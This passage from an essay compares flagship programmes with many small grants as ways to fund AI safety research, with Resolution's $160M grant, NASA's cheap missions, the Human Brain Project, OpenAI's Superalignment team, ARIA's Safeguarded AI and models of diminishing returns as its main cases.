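Another objection is that most research organisations can't grow so large. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding money it passed on to others. *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* calculates that a charity spending $100 million, half of it on staff at $200,000 each, would need 250 people. The Against Malaria Foundation could spend $65 million that year because it was buying bednets. Todd answered that founders should aim for cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale. A research group ten times as cost-effective as a physical project does as much good with $10 million as the project does with $100 million. Other readers gave Bell Labs and the 19 American universities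 that each spend over $1 billion a year on research as counterexamples. The author agreed that research organisations could grow larger than the essay had allowed, but thought that Bell Labs had spent much of its money on equipment.

AI safety groups can now spend large sums on computing power, much as charities do on bednets, so a group of 60 people can use a budget that would once have required hundreds. But current grants mostly fall short of Todd's threshold. Redwood's comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million. Resolution would reach $100 million a year only if it spent its whole grant within about 19 months, while it was still hiring.

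A project that can grow gradually is safer to fund than one that needs all its money at once, even if both have the same expected value on paper. If a project can start with $5 million and grow, the funder can stop when early work disappoints. With an untried project that needs $100 million at once, on plans that are hard to change, the funder learns little until the money is spent. A reader of *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* added that planning and pilots (small first stages that test whether a full programme is worth funding) can be cost-effective even if most of them lead nowhere, but accepted that some large projects are hard to pilot.

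### Resolution

Resolution is the clearest current example of a bet on a large programme. Its grant is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI was a new nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI and had previously worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain.

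Irving and his co-founders want principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in training and testing will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where researchers don't control the conditions. They hope that a better science of how neural networks learn will provide some of these reasons. If researchers understood the learning process well enough, they could use the training data and method alone to rule out certain outcomes.

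The founders also want *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not aim to find one for those. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. How much confidence this justifies will depend on how close they get.

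They argue for a single organisation because one line of research can supply what another lacks. For example, they study debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A theorem might show that debate is safe once each system has settled on its best strategy, but the theorem is useless if practical training never reaches that point. Researchers would need learning theory to tell whether it does. Similarly, Timaeus's research may show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, but not which behaviour to aim for. Work on supervising AI systems might identify that behaviour.

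The founders also intend to automate much of the research. They expect theory and experiment to provide separate checks on false progress, which would let people supervise more AI work at once. They were encouraged by AI models' progress in mathematics, including a result that settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős, but they are not confident that automation will work in time.

*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to Resolution with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It will pay for AI model usage and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. Holding back about a third of the money protects the funder if Resolution can't recruit. It offers less protection if the research goes badly, because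 an organisation can hire well and use plenty of computing power before any of its research has succeeded.

Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's sole funder at first, whereas *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists several funders for FAR.AI. Having one funder means Resolution spends less time raising money, but it could end if that foundation changed its mind.

Resolution will give a handful of research directors wide control over hiring, culture and research in their own areas, to keep some of the advantages of small teams. Its range is already broad enough to include a philosophy post, advertised in *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they want to be free to speak out if they find only obstacles. They also believe safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

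Putting several bets in one organisation exposes them all to its failure, for instance through a dispute among its leaders. The loss may be smaller than it appears. Suppose that there are six independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, and that any organisation has a 20% chance of collapsing first. The chance of at least one success is

- one organisation: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 37%
- six organisations: 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.1)⁶ ≈ 39%

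If working together raised each bet's chance of success from 10% to 11%, the single organisation would reach 40% and move ahead. If working together lowered it to 9%, the organisation's figure would fall to 35%. The effect of working together on research quality therefore matters more than the risk of collapse.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that the effect will be good. Resolution offered him a research post, then withdrew it because of his controversial public statements on politics. Ngo says Irving worried that academics new to the field might not want to join. He took this as a sign that Resolution will be a worse place for open-ended thinking than he had hoped. He argues that if Resolution becomes the rallying point for theoretical alignment research, its restrictions will affect the whole subject. He also thinks large alignment organisations have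 a poor record.

Ngo has a personal stake, and one person who replied to him thought Resolution was right to be worried. Even so, the episode shows a possible drawback of trying to attract senior academics, since an organisation that wants to reassure them may turn away unconventional researchers.

His other objection is that a system built to automate alignment research could also automate research that makes AI more capable. He wrote to Resolution about the dangers of automating alignment research while he was interviewing, before it withdrew the offer, so this concern did not come from the dispute. The objection applies to any organisation with the same plan, but one with $160 million can build a more powerful tool.

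An older objection is to theory itself. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticised the Alignment Research Center's mathematical research on heuristic arguments, arguing that progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks rather than sophisticated theory. Resolution is interested in the same line of research. Its founders concede that no theoretical nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They blame this partly on a lack of scale, but a larger budget won't help if the theory does not describe real networks.

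### One fund, about 60 projects

The Alignment Project instead spreads its money across many smaller projects. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and OpenAI, Microsoft and other backers joined later. In February 2026 it made its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. The fund's £27 million averages about £450,000 per grant, so Resolution's $160 million would cover roughly 280 such grants, if selectors could find that many good projects. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for the summer, but the fund's own page describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026.

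Small grants reach people who would probably never join an alignment organisation in Berkeley. Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto plans to generate simulated particle-physics data, for which researchers know the correct answers, and use it to test how AI systems learn. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is adapting statistical tools for rare events to estimate failures so unlikely that ordinary testing would never reveal them. Resolution also lists estimating very low probabilities among its interests. Jiang's project costs $165,000 in its first year and does not depend on anyone else's theory being right.

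OpenAI argues, in a passage quoted by Business Today, that a healthy field needs independent teams testing diverse assumptions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's gift as support for conceptual work that people can do outside the leading companies. Small grants suit that work, but this leaves out research that needs unreleased models or tight security. A collection of 60 projects also has no one responsible for filling the gaps between them. UK AISI's mentors, for example, can introduce professors to each other but can't reassign them.

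Several members of UK AISI's alignment team, which ran The Alignment Project, have left to found or join Resolution. They have experience with the small-grant model, so their decision to concentrate on one organisation deserves some weight, although founders naturally believe in what they are founding. Their departure also took experienced staff away from a programme that had been selecting and advising 60 teams, a loss not counted in Resolution's budget.

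*$1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises a similar worry in global health. It argues that very large grants draw talent towards the organisations that can pay most, where people tend to stay, and can price out smaller groups that are more likely to be innovative. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, argue for smaller organisations when it talks to funders, and pass some of its own grant on to researchers elsewhere. Passing on grant money would do most to offset the problem, but Resolution has described the budget for it only as "small".

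## How have large and small research programmes performed?

Grants as large as Resolution's are new to AI safety, so nobody can yet compare finished flagship programmes with finished small ones. Other fields have run both for decades. NASA's experience is especially useful because the agency switched in the 1990s from a few expensive spacecraft to many cheap ones, and analysts compared the two.

### NASA's cheap spacecraft

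When Daniel Goldin took charge of NASA in 1992, he told its staff to build missions "faster, better, cheaper". The agency capped budgets and schedules, used smaller spacecraft and launched more of them. *Evaluating Small Satellites* (Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, 1999) compared 10 science missions from before the change with 18 that NASA began under the new approach.

| | Traditional | Faster, better, cheaper |
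|---|---|---|
| Missions | 10 | 18 |
| Average cost (1998 dollars) | $654 million | $96 million |
| Average time from contract to launch | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Complete losses | 1 | 5 |
| Partial failures | 2 | 3 |
| Average science return (instrument-months) | 305 | 79 |

An instrument-month is one instrument collecting data for one month at its destination. Dividing average return by average cost gives

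- traditional: 305 ÷ 654 ≈ 0.47 instrument-months per million dollars
- cheap: 79 ÷ 96 ≈ 0.82 instrument-months per million dollars

By this measure, the cheap missions produced on average about three-quarters more per dollar, even with their failures included. But a few long-lived spacecraft account for much of the advantage, and the medians are almost equal, at 0.67 for traditional missions and 0.65 for cheap ones. The measure also counts every instrument as equally valuable. And as Mosher and colleagues point out, the cheap missions used components, testing methods and knowledge of space from the expensive ones, so part of the saving came from work that earlier budgets had paid for.

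The cheap missions failed more often, although the numbers are small. If both kinds were in fact equally reliable, chance alone would put at least five of the six complete losses among the cheap missions about 28% of the time. Each cheap failure also cost far less. The one traditional loss, Mars Observer, cost $942 million, whereas the five cheap ones cost $215 million together. As a share of everything spent on each group, the losses were

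- traditional: $942 million of about $6.5 billion, or 14%
- cheap: $215 million of about $1.7 billion, or 12%

One of the five, Clark, ran into problems and NASA cancelled it before launch. Cancelling a mission that had already cost several hundred million dollars would have been much harder.

The comparison was published shortly before NASA lost two more cheap missions, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, in late 1999. The Los Angeles Times (2000) gave the orbiter's cost as $125 million. If the lander cost about the same, the share of spending on cheap missions that was lost rises from 12% to about 24%, well above the figure for traditional missions.

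Estimates of the failure rate depend heavily on which missions are counted. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports Goldin's figures for eight years, in which ten of 146 payloads, worth $18 billion in total, failed. That 7% failure rate covers everything NASA launched. Howard McCurdy's book *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001) counts only the 16 missions under the new approach, of which six failed. Five of those failures were among the last six missions, so the policy would have looked much more successful if it had been judged after the first ten.

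Tony Spear, who had managed the successful Mars Pathfinder mission, attributed most of the failures to poor communication and to mistakes in engineering and management, rather than to exotic technology or the hazards of space (Spear, 2000, *NASA FBC Task Final Report*). The first missions had fitted their budgets fairly well, which encouraged NASA to set some of the later budgets too low and to add requirements along the way. NASA also needed many more project managers just as experienced staff were retiring or leaving for industry, so some managers took charge with less preparation than their predecessors.

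An independent review of the Mars programme reached a similar conclusion. Warwick reported its finding that the way NASA applied the approach had overloaded managers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and contributed directly to both Mars losses. According to Dr. Dobb's summary of the review, NASA had fixed the schedule, cost, scientific requirements and launch vehicle with too little margin in any of them, so only risk could vary. Goldin told a Senate panel that he had pushed too hard and stretched the system too thin.

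Neither review recommended going back to the old way of working. NASA's slides from the Mars review (2000) called the small-mission approach effective if "properly applied". The two losses still ended it, according to the National Research Council's *Principal-Investigator-Led Missions in the Space Sciences* (2006). A funder who prefers small projects can learn that many cheap efforts need many competent managers, and that early successes are a poor reason to cut budgets further. The evidence for these lessons is much stronger than the evidence that small missions were a bad idea in themselves.

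### Harder tasks for larger projects

Mosher and colleagues left the Hubble Space Telescope and the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory out of their comparison because small spacecraft could not have done the same science. That was reasonable, but it removed the missions for which size mattered most. Almost every such comparison has this problem. Funders tend to give large projects the harder tasks, so large projects may fail more often even if they are better than small ones at every task they attempt.

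Suppose that small teams solve 60% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, while large teams solve 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. A funder gives the small teams 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, and gives the large teams 10 easy problems and 90 hard ones. The results are

- small teams: 0.6 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 54.5 solved out of 100
- large teams: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 solved out of 100

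The large teams appear half as successful as the small ones, although they are better at both kinds of problem. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how hard each problem was before anyone tried it. Engineers can estimate that for a spacecraft, but the difficulty of AI alignment is one of the main points in dispute.

Some tasks can't be split among small projects. A recent paper on space telescopes, described in Universe Today, argues that ten small missions may never match one flagship, because engineers can't assemble a large sunshield or a more capable sensor from smaller ones. The paper also found that missions costing $250 million to $750 million were the quickest to produce science, taking about six years on average from the start of the project. Cheaper missions took longer. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a funder who wants results soon can't assume that the smallest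 project will deliver first.

Flagships also run late and over budget. In 2009 NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2014 at a total cost of about $5 billion. It launched in December 2021 and cost nearly $10 billion. The telescope works very well, and no collection of small missions would have replaced it. But a funder with a 2018 deadline would have spent the money without getting any observations by then.

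### Overruns

Webb's overrun was fairly typical of large projects, though its success was unusual. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

The average cost overrun varies widely by type of project. After inflation, it is 238% for nuclear waste storage, 73% for information technology, 26% for bridges and 1% for solar power. About 18% of the information technology projects went more than 50% over budget, and those went over by 447% on average. A manager who keeps $30 million in reserve for a $100 million system can therefore cover a small overrun, but not one of 447%, which would be $447 million.

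Flyvbjerg blames optimism, planners who understate costs to win approval, and long schedules that leave more time for something to go wrong. Solar farms do well because builders install the same panel thousands of times and improve as they go. Since a solar farm can itself be very large, repetition seems to matter more than size. Unlike proving a new theorem about neural networks, repairing training environments is repetitive, so a company can use the first hundred repairs to estimate how long the next hundred will take.

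Pooling reserves across projects can help control costs. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) describes a policy that set budgets at a level projects should stay within about 70% of the time. Managers held reserves for groups of projects rather than for each one, so they could move money to whichever project needed it, and cost performance improved across the portfolio. A foundation with several large grantees could pool reserves in the same way.

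Bridges and spacecraft are still a weak guide to research whose solution nobody knows. A bridge designer knows that bridges are possible, roughly what one costs and how to tell when it is finished. A spacecraft may fail for a trivial reason, but the failure is obvious when the signal stops. An alignment programme can finish on time and on budget and discover nothing useful. It can also produce a method that passes every test and then fails on a more capable model, in which case nobody would record a failure until much later. In research, going over budget is often less serious than never getting a result. Flyvbjerg's data are little help in estimating how often that happens, but they are a strong reason to distrust the schedule in any large proposal.

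### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project is a closer comparison, since it was a very large programme in basic research. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram claimed that scientists could build a working simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European Union chose his proposal as one of its first flagship projects, and it began in 2013. Its budget was €1 billion at launch, but it eventually spent around €600 million (Research Professional News, *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*). According to Science Times (2023), the EU provided about two-thirds of this, €406 million, in four phases. Laboratories competed for grants in each phase.

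Within a year, much of the field openly opposed the Human Brain Project. In July 2014 neuroscientists published a letter to the European Commission that eventually gathered more than 750 signatures. They objected that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and that its leaders had cut most cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour) from the core plan. Many also thought it was too early to simulate the whole brain, because nobody knew enough about how its parts worked. The signatories threatened to boycott the project's grants. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, and the project dissolved the three-man executive committee that Markram had led. Katrin Amunts, a brain-mapping specialist, was scientific director from 2016 until the project ended, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *European Union’s Human Brain Project Revolutionizes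 Neuroscience Research*.

Under new leaders, the Human Brain Project shifted towards shared tools and data. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), a review by five outside scientists, credits it with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience, leading brain atlases, simulation platforms and advances in computer chips modelled on the brain. EBRAINS, which carries on the project's infrastructure and so has an interest in a favourable review, calls the panel's verdict strongly positive in its *Independent expert report*.

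The Human Brain Project failed by its founder's standard, because it never simulated a human brain, but it succeeded by the European Commission's. Both judgements can be fair, since the project's aim changed while its funding continued. Flagships often survive this way, which makes them hard to evaluate afterwards. A list of achievements also can't show what the €607 million would have produced in ordinary grants.

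The project was spread across 155 institutions in 19 countries, according to the World Federation of Neurology's *Among the project’s highlight achievements are a three-dimensional, digital atlas* (2023). That averages about €3.9 million per institution over ten years, or €390,000 a year. The project centralised the choice of direction, but the scientists mostly stayed in their own laboratories. It therefore took on the main risk of a flagship, that one group of leaders picks the wrong approach for everyone, without gathering people in one place as Resolution intends to do. Its recovery depended on critics who were numerous, well informed and outside its control. In a field as small as AI safety, a single dominant organisation might employ most of the people able to make such criticisms.

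### Grant size and team size

Unlike case studies of single programmes, data on ordinary grants cover thousands of researchers. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie studied Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who held grants from the country's main science funding council. They compared each researcher's grant size with how many papers they went on to publish, how often other scientists cited those papers, and how well the most successful papers did.

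Fortin and Currie found that researchers with more funding had more impact on average, but less per dollar. Researchers whose funding rose did not reliably do better afterwards, and those who also had funding from Canada's health research council were no more productive than those who did not. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders would do better to spread money over more people than to concentrate it on an elite.

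To see how much diminishing returns can matter, suppose that impact grows with the square root of funding (an invented rule, not their estimate). Then

- doubling one researcher's grant: √2 ≈ 1.41 times the impact
- giving the same extra money to a second, equally good researcher: 2 times the impact

Selection works differently here than it did with spacecraft. Large grants usually go to people with strong records, who might have published more anyway. This should make large grants look more productive than they are, so the finding that they produced less per dollar is more convincing. However, typical grants in the scheme were only tens of thousands of dollars a year. The study is good evidence against doubling an established professor's grant, but it doesn't show whether an organisation of 60 people achieves something that no professor could.

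Team size has its own literature. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether a piece of work replaced what came before or built on it. For a paper, their measure uses three groups of later papers:

- A papers cite it but none of its references
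- B papers cite both it and at least one of its references
- C papers cite at least one of its references but not it.

The disruption score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C) and runs from −1 to 1. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 20, the score is 0.4. A high score means later scientists treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing the older work.

Disruption scores fell steadily as team size increased. This held when the same people moved between small and large teams, so the pattern is probably not just due to original scientists preferring small groups. Large teams were better at developing recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew more on older, less popular ones and their successes took longer to attract attention.

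For alignment, this favours small teams if the field still lacks the right idea, and large ones if it has a good idea that needs developing. Resolution's founders want some of both, which may be why they plan to give research directors so much control over their own areas. But people choose a team size partly to suit the problem, so the study can't show that splitting a large team would make its work more original.

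A bigger problem with both studies is that citations measure attention from other scientists, while a funder of AI safety wants less risk. A new attack on AI models may collect hundreds of citations without anyone fixing the weakness. An engineer who closes a loophole in a company's training system may prevent serious harm and publish nothing. Some well-cited safety papers may even increase risk by helping companies build more capable models. Diminishing returns in citations are therefore only a hint of diminishing returns in risk reduction, on which nobody has direct data.

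### Grants in 48 hours

Fast Grants, the best-known experiment in funding research quickly, began with a phone call in March 2020. According to Fortune (2023), Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen feared that America's National Institutes of Health was too slow to fund research on COVID-19. They launched the programme about ten days after they had the idea. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, academic scientists could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 and expect a decision within 48 hours. Their work had to offer some help against the pandemic within six months, and they had to publish it as a preprint, a draft released before peer review.

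The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most. According to RealKM (2021), they received 4,000 serious ones within a week and made more than 260 grants from over $50 million during 2020. That is roughly $190,000 per grant and about one grant for every 15 applications.

Cowen and his colleagues later surveyed the recipients. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the money had sped it up by a few months. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale University that became widely used. Its developers could not get money in time from their own School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

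Taken at face value, these answers imply little displacement. At most 36% of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, compared with 70% in the earlier example of a monitoring tool, and most of that 36% would have started or finished later. But scientists have reason to flatter a funder who has just paid them, and they may not know what other money would have turned up. The survey also covers only the winners, so it can't show whether a slower process would have picked better projects from the 4,000.

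Fast decisions carried little risk for several reasons. Applicants had to be lead researchers already working on COVID-19, so they had laboratories, staff and methods, and reviewers could rely on their records. Everyone also agreed on what the problem was, and it was clear whether a test detected the virus. Some AI safety work is similar, such as building evaluations for a known failure, and a 48-hour decision would probably suit it. A new institute with no staff and a disputed theory lacks these advantages, and a quick decision would save only a small part of its lead time. The survey therefore supports a narrower conclusion, though one that still applies to many foundations. If a competent group is ready to start, months of review can do more harm than the mistakes they prevent.

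### OpenAI's Superalignment team

At least one flagship programme in AI safety has collapsed. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

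OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, so the promise would have covered a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. The team doesn't seem to have received even that. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about half a dozen people who said that the company had never come close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the figure.

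Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever had also joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, so the conflict was about much more than computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

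The team had some scientific success. In December 2023 it published a way to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which often performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its teacher. Anthropic's first experiment with automated researchers in 2026 used the same kind of problem and measured progress in the same way. A cheap, early product of the programme was therefore still in use after the programme ended, and rivals could build on it because the team had published it.

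Ten months is too short to judge whether the four-year plan would have worked, but the episode is much better evidence about promises of resources. A flagship programme inside a company depends on resources that the company could use to make money instead, and an announcement gives the team no way to claim them. An outside cash grant is easier to enforce. Anyone relying on a company's promise would want to know how many processor-hours it covers, when they will be delivered and who can refuse a request.

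### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds high-risk research, with a budget of £800 million over five years (The Next Web, 2024). ARIA set aside £59 million over four years for its largest AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI (ARIA, 2024). The programme pursues numerical safety guarantees, which engineers can give for a bridge but not for a leading AI model.

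Under the original plan, people and AI systems would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counted as safe. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid together with a proof that it met the specification, and a "gatekeeper" would let it act only if the proof checked out. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three parts:

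- mathematical tools for writing the models and checking the proofs
- machine learning to train AI systems to use them, with £18 million for a single nonprofit organisation
- demonstrations in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

He hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have most of the skills the winner was supposed to develop. He already thought he would probably choose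 nobody, but he had not considered cancelling the competition until a colleague suggested it. The chief executive agreed in a single call.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of demonstrations on power grids and similar systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and says the programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools, which by then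 had all the funding they needed.

The new cybersecurity work looks quite different from the cancelled award. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invites three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs that it behaves as specified, for about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each from a total of £20 million. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds for six weeks, a separate group attacks the result for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing it and choosing the next target. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that labour, since a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what found it.

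As of autumn 2026, the programme is due to end in December 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA promises to name the winners of the first cybersecurity round in the coming months and sets 31 October as the next cut-off for proposals.

In under two years, progress elsewhere undermined the case for about 30% of the original budget. Large programmes are vulnerable to this because they commit to a forecast, and forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. The other problem was displacement, because the £18 million would have bought skills that AI companies were about to produce anyway. ARIA lost little by stopping because it had not yet made the award, although the applicants lost months of work. The mathematical tools survived because better AI models make them more useful.

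None of this shows that the approach reduces risk. The cybersecurity teams should provide some evidence fairly soon, when attackers try to break the verified software. The programme originally set out to answer a much harder question, which is whether similar proofs can ever cover an AI system acting in the open world.

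## How should a budget be split when payoffs can be estimated?

A funder with even rough estimates can start by moving money between uses until the last dollar in each does equal good. This rule works for any spending that can be divided into small amounts. Suppose the last million dollars spent on monitoring tools removes 0.03 risk points and the last million spent on computer security removes 0.01. Moving a million from security to monitoring would then remove about 0.02 more points. Each further move gains less because of diminishing returns, and the funder stops when the last million in each removes the same amount of risk.

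A budget that gets equal value from the last dollar spent on each option it funds can still have very unequal shares. Monitoring might get ten times as much money as security, for example. A third option gets nothing if its first million would remove less risk than the last million does elsewhere. A manager can divide engineers' hours the same way. To use the rule, though, a funder has to know how fast returns diminish, and in AI safety nobody has measured that.

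### Problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the returns on working on a problem using only the fact that its difficulty is very uncertain. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a precise description of human values, where people don't know the effort required even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test for this uncertainty is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the effort required.

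In his model, a problem has a fixed difficulty. Spending less than that achieves nothing, and spending that much solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows the difficulty, he spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible cost, L, and the highest, H. The true cost is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If everyone together spends x, the chance of a solution is

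- ln(x ÷ L) ÷ ln(H ÷ L)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar adds a chance of

- 1 ÷ (x × ln(H ÷ L))

so marginal value falls as 1/x. Ten times the spending makes the next dollar a tenth as useful.

If L is $1 million and H is $10 billion, every doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it takes the total from $20 million to $40 million or from $2 billion to $4 billion. At a total of $100 million, the next million adds about 0.11 points. If the field has already spent that $100 million and failed, the next million adds about 0.22 points, roughly twice as much, because the failure has ruled out the possibility that success costs $100 million or less.

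The equal-value rule is easy to apply when returns are logarithmic. Suppose that solving problem A is worth twice as much as solving problem B, and that people are equally unsure how hard each one is. The last dollar spent on each problem then does equal good when A has twice as much money as B. These amounts include everyone's spending. If others have put $180 million into A and $20 million into B, a funder with $100 million should bring the totals to $200 million and $100 million by giving $20 million to A and $80 million to B, even though solving A is worth more.

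The same pattern may hold for whole fields. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and are largely unrelated to their benefits. If people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of resources brings roughly equal benefit. This holds fairly well when people choose problems in other ways. In one of his simulations, researchers worked on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. After 1,000 units of effort, the return on the next unit was about a quarter of the return after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

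There is some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States rose roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, which fits this pattern, although drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons too. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones. AI safety is a young field, and if its returns follow a square root, ten times the spending would leave the next dollar about a third as useful, compared with a tenth under logarithmic returns. Funders could then put much more into one area before moving on.

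Returns can also fall faster than this. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* argues that progress approaches a ceiling if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can tell fairly reliably which are best. Some problems also turn out to be impossible. When Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied the 1/x rule to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he warned that his conclusions depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption and could change substantially with a different rate. A logarithm is a sensible default for a funder who knows nothing about a problem's structure, but any knowledge of that structure should inform the estimate.

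Funders often know that a project needs a minimum amount of effort. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an uncertain part and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort. The first 999 units can't finish the task, however lucky the researchers are.

### A programme that must be bought whole

The following invented example has a budget of $100 million. Spending x million on cheap measures removes

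- 0.5 × ln(1 + x ÷ 5) risk points

This is close to a logarithm once x is large. The first $20 million removes 0.80 points, and the other $80 million removes only another 0.72. A flagship programme costs $80 million and has a 20% chance of removing 10 points. It removes none if it fails or gets less than the full amount.

| Cheap measures | Flagship | Expected risk points removed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | nothing | 1.52 |
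| $50 million | $50 million | 1.20 |
| $21 million | $79 million | 0.82 |
| $20 million | $80 million | 2.80 |

A funder who starts in the first row and applies the equal-value rule will stay there, because moving one million to the flagship lowers the total by about 0.005 points. Each further million also lowers the total until the eightieth, which raises it to the highest figure in the table. A funder following the rule finds only improvements that a small step can reach, so with a programme like this the funder has to compare complete packages.

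The even split in the second row is a natural compromise between colleagues who disagree, but it is worse than either side's preferred split. Two foundations with $50 million each face the same problem. Neither can fund the flagship alone, and if each contributes $30 million without consulting the other, together they will have spent $60 million on an unfinished programme.

The flagship's real price is what its $80 million would otherwise have achieved, which is the 0.72 points from the least useful part of the cheap spending. It is worth buying if its expected benefit is larger:

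- 10 × chance of success > 1.52 − 0.80
- chance of success > about 7.2%

The flagship would therefore still be the better choice even if the 20% estimate were almost three times too high. The earlier hypothetical $100 million programme, worth an expected 0.2 points, would not be the better choice, because it would take the entire budget and displace all 1.52 points.

The choice depends on cost as well as probability. If the flagship ran 25% over budget, it would use the whole $100 million and still yield more, at 2.00 points against 1.52. If it ran 26% over, which is the average for bridges in Flyvbjerg's data, the money would run out just before completion and the funder would get nothing.

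The break-even chance also depends heavily on how much money there is:

| Total budget | Lowest chance of success that justifies the flagship |
|---|---|
| $80 million | 14.2% |
| $100 million | 7.2% |
| $200 million | 2.5% |
| $500 million | 0.9% |

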